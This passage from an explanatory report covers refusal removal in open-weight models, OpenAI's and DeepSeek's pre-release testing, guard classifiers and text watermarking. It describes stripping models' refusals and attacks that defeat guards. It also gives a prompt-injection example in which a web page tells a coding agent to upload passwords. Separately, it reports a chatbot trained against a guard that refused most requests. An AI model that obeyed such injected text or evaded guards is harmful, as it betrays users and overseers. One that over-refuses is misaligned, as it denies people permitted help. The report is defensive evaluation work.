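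| Model | Knowledge | Compliance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, original | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Largest, modified | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Smallest, modified | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The "safety gap", the difference between the original and modified versions, grew with model size. The original models scored low at nearly every size, so a developer who tested only those would have seen almost no increase in danger from the smallest model to the largest.

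The product may understate the growth in knowledge. Each question had four possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would score about 25%. After a simple correction for guessing, the score doubles from about 40% for the smallest model to about 80% for the largest.

In other ways the measure may exaggerate the danger. The knowledge questions were harmless, and a model that can pick the right answer from four may not be able to guide someone through a difficult procedure. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that models may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. One of their two techniques for removing refusals lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the other had little effect on quality. The results show convincingly that refusals are easy to lose, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could build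 a weapon with the modified models.

The 70-billion-parameter model was an exception because it complied with many more dangerous requests than the others even before modification. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this model as Llama 3.3, but the paper's summary lists Llama 3.1, a discrepancy that matters to anyone choosing between the two versions. The researchers found the same widening gap in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, but would need to test more families to know how general it is. The models also lacked special protection against modification, although the paper cites later work that found existing protections fairly brittle.

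### OpenAI's worst-case test

In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that the leading open-weight developers were testing their models after removing the safeguards. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss, which it released on 5 August.

According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI simulated a well-equipped attacker by training gpt-oss-120b further to be as dangerous as possible in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. It used its own advanced training methods, which most attackers would not have. The resulting model still did not reach "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models on biology tests and found that on most of them an existing model already scored at or near the same level.

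Trying to make a model dangerous by modifying it is a much more informative test of an open-weight release than counting refusals. If a skilled team with plenty of computing power cannot make the model very dangerous, less capable attackers probably cannot either. But attackers have years to improve their methods and combine the model with new tools, while OpenAI had to decide before the release. Outsiders also have only OpenAI's account of how hard it tried, and they cannot check the result directly because publishing the modified model would be unsafe.

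OpenAI's two-part test covers whether a model is below a dangerous level in absolute terms and how much it adds to what people can already download. DeepSeek later used both ideas to decide when it would publish weights.

### DeepSeek's release tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing systemic risk. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading models available only through a controlled service. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, gives the fullest account of the resulting tiers.

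| Tier | Position in a risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Normal assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, testing without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | No release unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin |

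DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. A model that is mediocre overall but exceptionally good at cyberattacks can therefore face the L3 conditions. DeepSeek also approves the hosted service and the downloadable weights separately, so it could offer such a model through its API and keep the weights private.

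A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek does not want to reach, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after mitigation. DeepSeek bases its red lines on a framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The lines depend on who might cause the harm, where the model is used and what it enables people to do.

The margin has to be large enough to absorb the uncertainty in the tests. If a red line were a 1% rate of compliance with some type of dangerous request, 300 prompts without a failure would leave no margin, because the true rate could still be about 1%. With 3,000 such prompts, the upper limit on the true rate would be 0.1%, which would leave a margin. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that it does not promise to publish the full analysis of the margin, so outsiders could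 learn that DeepSeek found a margin "sufficient" without learning how large it was.

The lower tiers have a different weakness. Each powerful open-weight release raises the baseline for judging the next one. If a competitor publishes a model that is dangerously good at planning cyberattacks, DeepSeek could classify a slightly weaker model as L1, although it might have been L2 or L3 a month earlier. This is partly reasonable, because the weaker model adds little to what attackers already have. But several such models can still increase the total risk, for example by making the ability cheaper or easier to use. DeepSeek includes both marginal and cumulative risk in its estimates, which could help if it gives the cumulative part enough weight.

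*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without the safeguards that run on its servers. This is clearly better than testing only the hosted service, but the model still has its safety training, and the Llama 3 results show how misleading a test of such a model can be. To learn what a determined attacker could do, DeepSeek would also need to remove the model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

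The ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members from inside the company, including managers and people from the product and safety teams. It can invite outside experts when it considers them necessary. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of those that manage its release, but the final decision is still made inside the company, which benefits from releasing popular models.

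The policy's status became less clear within a day, when the Chinese news site Guancha noticed on 4 December that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, though other people had saved copies (观察者网, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026). The policy commits DeepSeek to stating in each model card that it completed the assessment, which risks the assessment covered and why it decided to release the model, so the card for its next open-weight model should be an early sign of whether DeepSeek is following the policy.

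## How do the bundled guard models work, and how reliable are they?

A guard model is usually a language model that a developer has trained further on labelled prompts and responses to classify text. The best ones score around 90% on common tests, but results depend heavily on the policy, the language and who labelled the examples. In two outside comparisons from 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 87% and 38% on the same measure. Because harmful messages are rare on most services, even a good guard model can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

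### Training a guard

A developer builds a guard model by fine-tuning a general-purpose language model on examples labelled with the correct verdict. Google's *ShieldGemma* documentation, for instance, describes guards built on Gemma 2 that deployers can train further for their own purposes. The amount of training data varies widely. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 10,500 examples for ShieldGemma and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.1 million for Mistral's guard, though many of these pair the same text with a different question.

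To build the examples for its guard model, Qwen collected some prompts for each category of harm and had language models write more (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). It also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Models with safety training usually refuse to write harmful responses, so Qwen generated these with models that had not had this training.

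Several larger Qwen models then voted on the labels. On a sample that people had labelled, the combined votes reached an *F1 score* above 0.9. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A guard model gets a good F1 score only if its precision and recall are both high. Other models supplied many of Qwen3Guard's training labels, so it may have learned some of their mistakes.

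### From score to verdict

Llama Guard and the Gen version of Qwen3Guard write their verdicts as text, for example "unsafe" followed by a category. ShieldGemma and Shieldstral return a score between 0 and 1. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a raw number, or *logit*, for every token it could write next. The score uses only the logits for "yes" and "no":

score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

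If "yes" has a logit of 2 and "no" has a logit of 1, the score is about 0.73. Calvi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for both guards in their tests, so the guards flagged a text whenever "yes" was more likely than "no". A deployer can choose a different threshold.

Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, its guard detects 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The other two rows are invented to show what a lower and a higher threshold might do.

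| Threshold | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 960 | 40 | 59,940 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 200 | 4,995 | 13.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 60 more harmful messages but adds nearly 40,000 false alarms. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if a flag only adds a link to a helpline, but if it hides a message until a member of staff has read it, staff would have to review about 61,000 messages.

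The same arithmetic shows how a test score can mislead. On a test set where half the messages are harmful, the guard in the middle row would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 94%. On the service's own traffic, the same guard has an F1 of about 8%.

Mistral AI describes Shieldstral's score as calibrated, which should mean that about 80% of messages scoring 0.8 violate the policy. That can be true only for a particular mix of violating and non-violating messages. If it is true when half the messages violate the policy, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a message is a violation. When only one message in 1,000 violates the policy, and the messages are otherwise similar, the same score means odds of 4 to 999, or a chance of about 0.4%.

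A second check can make the flags much more reliable. If another guard with the same error rates examines the 20,880 flagged messages, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 810 harmful messages and about 400 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the final flags will be correct. In practice, both guards will probably misjudge some of the same messages, so the improvement will be smaller. The second check can also run without delaying the user. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes how the company sometimes runs its internal guard, Safety Reasoner, in the background and intervenes later if the guard finds something unsafe.

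### Who writes the policy

The main difference between the designs is how much of the policy the deployer can choose.

| Guard | Policy | Output | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Fixed harm categories | Label and categories | Hard to adapt to an unusual product |
| Qwen3Guard | Fixed categories, strict or loose | Label, at the end or for each token | Only two levels of strictness |
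| gpt-oss-safeguard | Deployer's written policy | Reasoning and labels | Slow and expensive to run |
| Shieldstral | Deployer's yes-or-no question | Score from 0 to 1 | A separate run for each question |

Deployers can use a guard model with fixed categories as a filter straight away. But as Calvi and colleagues point out, content that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool could be very harmful on a mental-health platform, and the guard gives it the same label in both.

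Qwen3Guard partly deals with this with a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". To create the label, Qwen trained a strict model and a lenient one on different mixes of examples, then gave it to the texts on which they disagreed. Deployers can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, criticise these modes as too coarse, because a company cannot be strict about one category and lenient about another. Their competing guard has a continuous threshold and lets the deployer choose the categories for each request.

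gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about the deployer's policy before it labels a text. The deployer can read this reasoning, which may help to find an ambiguous rule. OpenAI warns, however, that the reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy. It has also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, so a large company with one stable policy may do better to train its own.

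Wu and colleagues tested whether the explanations from gpt-oss-safeguard and two other guards pointed to the right evidence. The overlap with the passages annotators chose was below 15% in every case. This measure counts shared words, so a correct explanation in different words can also score low. Even so, a moderator should not assume that the stated reason is the relevant one.

Shieldstral takes the deployer's question and an instruction about how strict to be. To make its answers depend on the question, Calvi and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each violated one policy but not a similar one. They then used each rewritten text twice, with the answer "yes" for the policy it violated and "no" for the other. Shieldstral answers in a single token, while gpt-oss-safeguard writes a long chain of reasoning first.

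### Stopping a response halfway

Most guards check a response only once it is complete, by which time a chatbot user may have read most of it. In the Stream version of Qwen3Guard, extra components on the model's last layer classify each token as it arrives. Training these components required knowing where in a response the harm starts, and human annotators often disagree about the exact token.

Qwen used an automatic method to find where each harmful response became unsafe. It cut the response off after every token and had several models complete each truncated version. It then marked the harm as starting at the first token where at least 85% of the completions were unsafe or controversial and a judge model also classified the text so far as unsafe. In use, Stream raises an alarm only after it has flagged two tokens in a row, which reduces spurious interruptions.

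In a test of 813 responses, Stream's first alarm fell in the sentence that human annotators had chosen about 86% of the time. In 569 samples that also included a model's reasoning, it detected the harm within 128 tokens about two-thirds of the time. According to Qwen, Stream is on average about two points less accurate than Gen. The gap can be much larger for the smallest version, which deployers with little memory are most likely to choose. Its F1 on prompts in many languages fell from 74.8% with Gen to 64.4% with Stream.

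An application can also have the model try again instead of cutting the response off. Qwen did this by combining Stream with a system that holds back 40 tokens and rolls back when it finds a problem. The share of safe responses rose from 48% to 86% according to one judge model, and from 65% to 96% according to another. Users had to wait for an average of 70 extra tokens. The judges' final rates differ by ten points, so these safety rates depend on which model does the scoring.

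### LlamaFirewall and agents

An agent needs more checks than a chatbot because it reads material from strangers and can act on it. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines several checks. According to Wang and Li, the small classifier Prompt Guard 2 scans for attacks, while a large language model analyses the meaning of what is happening. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might consult a web page that contains hidden instructions to upload the company's passwords. The classifier might detect the instructions when the agent opens the page. If it doesn't, the larger model might still detect that uploading passwords has nothing to do with fixing a bug. Code Shield can inspect any code the agent writes.

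Combining checks reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. If two checks each stop 80% of attacks and make independent mistakes, only 4% of attacks get past both. If each also has a false-positive rate of 2%, together they wrongly stop almost 4% of harmless steps. An agent that takes 50 steps to finish a task would then have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. A false-positive rate that would be tolerable in a chatbot may therefore be far too high for an agent, unless the agent can recover from an unnecessary stop.

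Wang and Li also criticise LlamaFirewall for being slow and supporting few languages besides English. They promote a competing product that uses a single model for everything, so a deployer should measure the delay in its own system before relying on their comparison.

### What the developers measured

In OpenAI's main test, the model receives several policies at once and gets credit for a text only if its labels are right under all of them. OpenAI reports the share of texts with every label right, before and after it fine-tuned the gpt-oss models as guards:

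| Size | Original gpt-oss | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 120b | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| 20b | 32.1% | 43.6% |

OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, slightly below both guards, and Safety Reasoner did best with 52.2%.

A score of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If the guard's mistakes were independent, it would need to be right about 86% of the time on each of five policies, or about 93% on each of ten, to get that score. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so an outsider cannot work out how often a deployer with only one should expect a wrong label. The texts and policies are also internal, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test.

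The gain from fine-tuning was much smaller on public data. On the moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had an F1 of 82.9%, compared with 80.4% for the original gpt-oss-120b. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, the scores were 79.3% and 76.7%. Fine-tuning may have helped mainly with OpenAI's own policies, or with applying several policies at once.

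Qwen reports an average F1 of 90.0% for its largest guard on seven sets of English prompts, ahead of 87.0% for its best competitor, PolyGuard. But Qwen3Guard has two modes, and Qwen used the higher-scoring one for each dataset, whereas a deployer has to pick a mode without knowing the correct labels. Averaging Qwen's published scores separately for each mode gives about 86% for both, slightly below PolyGuard. On English responses, Qwen3Guard still leads in strict mode alone, with nearly 84% against 80% for Ai2's WildGuard.

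When Calvi and colleagues at Mistral compared Shieldstral with Qwen3Guard, they averaged the results from Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, which gives it a lower score than Qwen's own method does. Shieldstral's average F1 on text was 84.9%, the same as that of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is almost seven times its size. On images, Shieldstral scored 83.8% and the next-best guard scored 77.6%.

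Mistral also wrote a test of how well guards follow unfamiliar policies. To make each pair of examples, a language model rewrites one harmless text twice, adding a different but related kind of harm each time. One version might describe physical violence and the other a kidnapping, and a guard asked about physical violence should answer "yes" only for the first. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%.

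Shieldstral had an advantage on this test because it was trained on the same type of pairs, although Mistral used different categories and different models to write the test. In an earlier experiment, adding such pairs to the training data raised F1 from 61% to 84%. Guards with fixed categories were at a disadvantage because a guard that correctly labels the kidnapping text "unsafe" still gets the question about violence wrong. Their low scores therefore reflect their inflexibility, which was already clear from their design, and don't necessarily mean that they miss dangerous content.

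### What outsiders found

TRACE covers prompts, final responses and *reasoning traces*, the text that some models write while working through a problem. Wu and colleagues had four models answer 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. Two of the four had been edited so that they no longer refused requests. Three other models labelled everything by majority vote, and people labelled the items for which those models gave no usable evidence.

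The 18 guards had an average F1 of 76% on prompts, 71% on final responses and 66% on reasoning traces. Qwen3Guard's largest version scored 88% on prompts and 84% on final responses, close to what Qwen had reported. On reasoning traces it scored 76%, compared with 84% in Qwen's own test. A service that shows users a model's reasoning can therefore expect a guard to make more mistakes on the reasoning than on prompts or final responses.

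*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 English prompts. The next table compares F1 scores on prompts from this test, TRACE and Qwen's own comparison.

| Guard | Qwen's comparison | TRACE | Harsh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.3 | 88.3 | 75.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8 | 86.4 | 73.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Not tested | 87.0 | 38.0 |
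| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9 | 66.5 | 46.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 70.4 (9B) | 60.5 (9B), 49.4 (2B) | 58.6 (2B) |

Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma did poorly in all three. About 57% of TRACE's prompts are unsafe, so a tool that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 73%, higher than either guard's. This is a weak result for guards that many deployers know, though it doesn't make them useless, since a tool that blocks everything has no practical value.

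The two scores for gpt-oss-safeguard are much harder to reconcile. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, it missed 75% of the unsafe prompts. About 85% of the test items come from one dataset of naturally occurring text, which an automatic classifier scored for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues counted anything scoring above 0.5 as unsafe, including profanity. gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 9% of the profanity, which may mean that swearing did not violate the policy it was applying. But it also caught only 37% of the violent content, so the treatment of profanity doesn't fully explain the missed prompts.

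The precision figures are also inconsistent. The main table gives gpt-oss-safeguard a precision of 81%, but the counts in the paper's chart imply about 59%. The table and chart agree for Qwen's guard but not for several others. TRACE seems the better guide to how gpt-oss-safeguard handles deliberately harmful requests, while the other study suggests that it may not catch everyday abuse unless the deployer's policy clearly covers it.

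Some comparisons of guard models contain less new evidence than they appear to. Wang and Li report that their guard outperforms Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard, but the competitors' scores match Qwen's published figures down to the decimals. The scores appear to be copied from Qwen, and in that case they can't confirm Qwen's results. Artificial Analysis notes in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that there is still no common standard for evaluating guards. It produced its own comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes guard models, but describes the analysis as independent.

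### Over-blocking

Harsh and colleagues rank guards by detection rate because they consider missed harm worse than false alarms. Qwen3Guard came first, with a detection rate of 84%. Its precision was 69%, and it flagged about 46% of the prompts labelled safe. When the researchers counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as safe, its detection rate fell to 47% and its false-positive rate to about 7%.

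A false-positive rate of 46% would make most products unusable, but the rate is probably lower in ordinary conversation. About four in five of the "safe" prompts had toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5, so they were borderline, and a stricter reader might have labelled many of them unsafe.

TRACE takes most of its safe material from real conversations with a chatbot. PolyGuard's 8-billion-parameter version had the best balance on prompts, missing 9.6% of unsafe ones and flagging 9.1% of safe ones. On the service with a million messages, it would catch about 904 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flag about 91,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be right. A deployer could not send all the flagged messages to human reviewers, and blocking them would annoy many users.

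Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma blocked far too much, while Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard were more likely to let harmful content through. But Harsh and colleagues found that the smallest ShieldGemma missed 55% of unsafe prompts and had the highest precision of any guard they tested. Because a guard can be strict in one study and lenient in another, deployers should measure how often it blocks safe content and how often it misses harmful content on a sample of their own traffic.

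Over-blocking can also spread from a guard to the main model. Qwen trained a small chatbot to produce responses that Qwen3Guard would classify as safe. After this training, the chatbot refused 97% of the test requests, up from 13%. Most of those requests were harmful, so many refusals were reasonable. But when Qwen also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the chatbot refused only 5%, and WildGuard still classified 98% of its responses as safe.

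### When the policies disagree

Some errors on these tests reflect disagreement about what should be allowed. Qwen3Guard's largest version scores higher in loose mode on ToxicChat (83%, versus 69% in strict mode), but higher in strict mode on Aegis, a stricter dataset (91%, versus 76% in loose mode).

Qwen found that datasets disagree more about prompts than about responses. Its explanation is that some people prefer to let a doubtful prompt through and check the answer, while others prefer to block the prompt. If a novelist asks how a character might poison someone, one guard might block the question while another checks the answer for a usable recipe, and both could be working as their designers intended.

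The gap is widest for politics. On Qwen's own Chinese dataset of politically sensitive prompts, Qwen3Guard scored 89%, PolyGuard 48% and ShieldGemma 13%. None of ShieldGemma's four categories covers politics, so its low score mostly shows that Google did not train it for this. The categories don't cover profanity either, so its 14% detection rate for profanity in the test by Harsh and colleagues isn't really a failure. Its 17% rate for harassment is more clearly a failure, because harassment is one of the four categories.

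### Differences between languages

Shieldstral's good average hides large differences between languages. These are F1 scores on prompts from Calvi and colleagues:

| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 91.4 | 83.5 | 77.9 | 55.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.7 | 87.4 | 83.9 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.6 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 65.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 91.4 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 41.8 |
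| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56.9 | 44.6 | 51.5 | 42.8 |

Shieldstral beats gpt-oss-safeguard in English but trails it by 23 points in Indonesian. All ten guards in this comparison did worse in Indonesian than in English, so the Indonesian examples may be harder or their labels less reliable. OpenAI's own language scores for gpt-oss-safeguard are less useful to a deployer because they measure how well it answers exam questions as a chatbot.

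Qwen says that its guard supports 119 languages, but its accuracy varies among them. On one multilingual set of prompts, the largest version scored 92% in English and 75% in Indonesian in strict mode. In loose mode, its average over 30 less common languages was 44%. A deployer who chose loose mode after testing it in English could get very poor protection in other languages.

Qwen compared guards on English prompts and their Chinese translations. On ToxicChat prompts, Llama Guard 4 fell from 51% in English to 48% in Chinese, and ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version fell from 69% to 63%. In TRACE, by contrast, 17 of the 18 guards did better on Chinese prompts than on English ones. But Wu and colleagues sampled TRACE's prompts for each language separately, so the Chinese ones may just be easier, which makes Qwen's comparison fairer.

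A guard can also get its ability to handle other languages from its base model. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM trained Granite Guardian only on English data. Its top versions still scored 85% or 86% on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets from researchers at the European Commission that also covers French, German, Italian and Spanish. IBM credits the multilingual base model. However, an average over all 40 datasets could hide a weak result in one language.

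### Does a guard share its base model's weaknesses?

Qwen3Guard is built from the Qwen3 models, and a deployer may well use it to check a Qwen3 chatbot. If the base model can't interpret some slang or a regional language, the chatbot and its guard could both miss the same harmful meaning.

TRACE provides a partial test, because two of its four answering models came from the Qwen3 family and two from Gemma 4. Qwen3Guard's largest version had an F1 of 84% on responses from both families. The smallest did worse on Qwen's reasoning traces (70%) than on Gemma's (76%), but showed no such gap on final responses. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version scored 51% on responses from Gemma and 62% on those from Qwen. Llama Guard 2, which has no connection with Gemma, showed a similar drop, so the Gemma responses were probably harder for guards that flag too much, rather than exposing a weakness that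 ShieldGemma shares with Gemma.

These averages can't settle the question because they don't show whether the guard fails on the same requests as the model it protects. A better test would collect only the harmful answers that a Qwen3 chatbot gave, then count how many Qwen3Guard missed and how many an equally accurate guard from another family missed. Until someone runs this test, using an unrelated guard is a sensible precaution, but it hasn't been proven to work better.

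Shared origins can also affect the tests. Wu and colleagues found that guards built on Qwen models generally did better than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. One of the three models that labelled TRACE was also from Qwen. Its label could not override the other two, but where it classifies harmful content the same way as Qwen-based guards, it may have raised those guards' scores slightly.

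### Deliberate evasion

Ordinary test scores are a poor measure of how well a guard resists people who try to get past it. Wu and colleagues included ten kinds of attack in their tests. The most damaging one cut the F1 of YuFeng-XGuard, the best guard on final responses, from 86% to 35%. The largest Qwen3Guard fell from 84% to 6%, and gpt-oss-safeguard from 81% to 8%. None of the 18 guards performed well against this attack at any stage. Qwen acknowledges that its guard may fail against sophisticated, targeted attacks.

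A guard also has to read hostile text without obeying it. When OpenAI tested whether a user's message could override earlier instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the original gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI ran this test with the models acting as chatbots, a use it advises against for gpt-oss-safeguard, so the rate may differ when the model is classifying content. Deployers who expect attacks would need to test the guard with hostile instructions inside the texts it classifies.

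## How do the bundled watermarks work, and who can detect them?

SynthID Text, the watermark in Google's toolkit for Gemma, works best on long, open-ended passages. Detectors often miss the watermark in text that is short, factual or heavily edited. Since October 2026, anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account has been able to check images, audio and video for SynthID watermarks, but there is no public detector for text from Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT. People who run downloaded weights can generate text without a watermark.

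### A tournament between words

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID Text changes the source of that randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves still look random, but someone who knows pi can check a record of the game and see where they came from. SynthID Text uses a secret key in place of pi, so someone who has the key can check a text for the watermark.

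For each new token, the software goes through these steps:

1. **Seed.** It combines the key with the last few tokens to get a starting number for a pseudorandom generator. With Google's suggested setting, the window is five tokens long, made up of four earlier tokens and the one the model is about to choose.
2. **Scores.** The generator gives each candidate token a score for every round, which in the simplest version is 0 or 1. The scores look like coin tosses, but anyone with the key can calculate them again later.
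3. **Entrants.** The software draws candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely word enters many times and an unlikely one rarely enters. As *MirrorMark* (2026) explains, the number of entrants doubles with each extra round.
4. **Rounds.** Candidates meet in pairs and the higher score wins, with ties settled at random. The model writes the final winner.

Thirty rounds would need about a billion entrants, so in practice the software calculates the result directly. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for one round:

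new probability = old probability × (1 + score − r)

Here *r* is the combined probability of all the tokens that scored 1. Suppose a model is describing a kitchen knife, and its options for the next word are "sharp" (50%), "keen" (30%) and "thin" (20%). If only "keen" scores 1, then *r* is 0.3. The probability of "keen" rises to 0.3 × 1.7, or 51%, while "sharp" falls to 35% and "thin" to 14%. The next round uses new scores and may lower the probability of "keen" instead.

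Over many different contexts, a token scores 1 half the time and *r* also averages one half, so the multiplier averages 1. The watermark makes "keen" more likely after some phrases and less likely after others, but overall the word appears about as often as it would without the watermark. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that this holds for any number of rounds. Repeated phrases would be an exception, because the same words always produce the same scores, so SynthID Text leaves recently repeated sequences unmarked.

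### What the detector counts

To check a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate each token's scores and averages them. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) describes this simple average as one of the standard ways to detect the mark. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, since its author chose the words without regard to the key.

Marked text averages more. In a single round between two different tokens, there are four equally likely pairs of scores, and in three of them at least one token has a 1. The winner's average score is therefore 0.75. If both candidates are the same token, there is nothing to choose between and the average stays at 0.5. When that happens half the time, the overall average is

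0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625

Over 200 tokens, the average for unmarked text has a standard error of √(0.25/200), or about 0.035. A result of 0.625 is about 3.5 standard errors above 0.5, which would happen by chance in roughly one in 5,000 unmarked texts.

Real systems use many rounds and score each one, which provides more evidence. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that later rounds add less because fewer real alternatives remain by then. Some detectors therefore give later rounds less weight, though in practice weighted and simple averages perform about equally well.

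### Short and predictable texts

The next table extends the one-round example. It assumes that the detector's threshold wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts.

| Tokens | Candidates identical | Average score | Standard errors above 0.5 | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Half the time | 0.625 | 1.8 | About 26% |
| 200 | Half the time | 0.625 | 3.5 | About 89% |
| 400 | Half the time | 0.625 | 5.0 | Over 99% |
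| 200 | 90% of the time | 0.525 | 0.7 | About 5% |
| 5,000 | 90% of the time | 0.525 | 3.5 | About 89% |

The text's predictability affects detection even more than its length. When the candidates are identical 90% of the time, the signal is a fifth as strong, so the detector needs 25 times as much text.

A watermark can't affect the choice of a word when only one word is right. Anthropic's example is the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", which has to be "Mathematica". Much computer code is similarly predictable, although its comments can vary more. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) picks out eight words that could easily have been different in a 55-word paragraph. In its illustration, seven of the eight match the key in marked text, compared with four in unmarked text. But an unmarked paragraph would match on seven or more by chance about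 3.5% of the time, so one paragraph is weak evidence.

OpenAI's figures for its own text watermark, textGrain, show the same pattern. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (about 150 words) on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI described the detection rates for mathematics as "substantially lower".

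A model's settings can also affect how reliably it watermarks text. *Temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at very low temperatures it nearly always chooses the most likely one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six older Claude models may not reliably mark their text when a customer changes the temperature or two related settings.

### From the Gemini experiment to current use

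Google DeepMind published SynthID Text in *Nature* in October 2024, with results from a live experiment. Google randomly sent users' prompts to either the ordinary model or a version that added the watermark, according to Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content*. The researchers analysed about 20 million responses from the Gemini chatbot, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly. In a smaller study, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side, and their ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and grammar did not differ significantly either.

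Random assignment makes this good evidence that the watermark did not noticeably harm ordinary chatbot answers. The ratings are a fairly crude measure, since users may not notice a small factual error or bother to rate the answer. The experiment also didn't test detection, so despite its huge sample, it doesn't support claims about how reliably the detector works.

Google now appears to mark text from the Gemini API as well as the chatbot, but developers have had trouble confirming this. In the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a developer whose small European game uses Gemini to write scenes asked whether the text was marked, because EU law requires marking. The first person to reply said that it was not and that Google had no plans to mark it, but later checked with colleagues and corrected the answer, saying that Google does mark the text. According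 to a further reply, Google does not publish when it started marking each model's output.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID Text to watermark Claude's text. The company marks text from new models worldwide, including text that customers get through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, and has extended the mark to many older models. OpenAI announced textGrain in October 2026. It planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks, while API customers anywhere could turn the mark on themselves. OpenAI says textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tested, including SynthID Text, but Rijo found no figures for the comparison.

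### Editing

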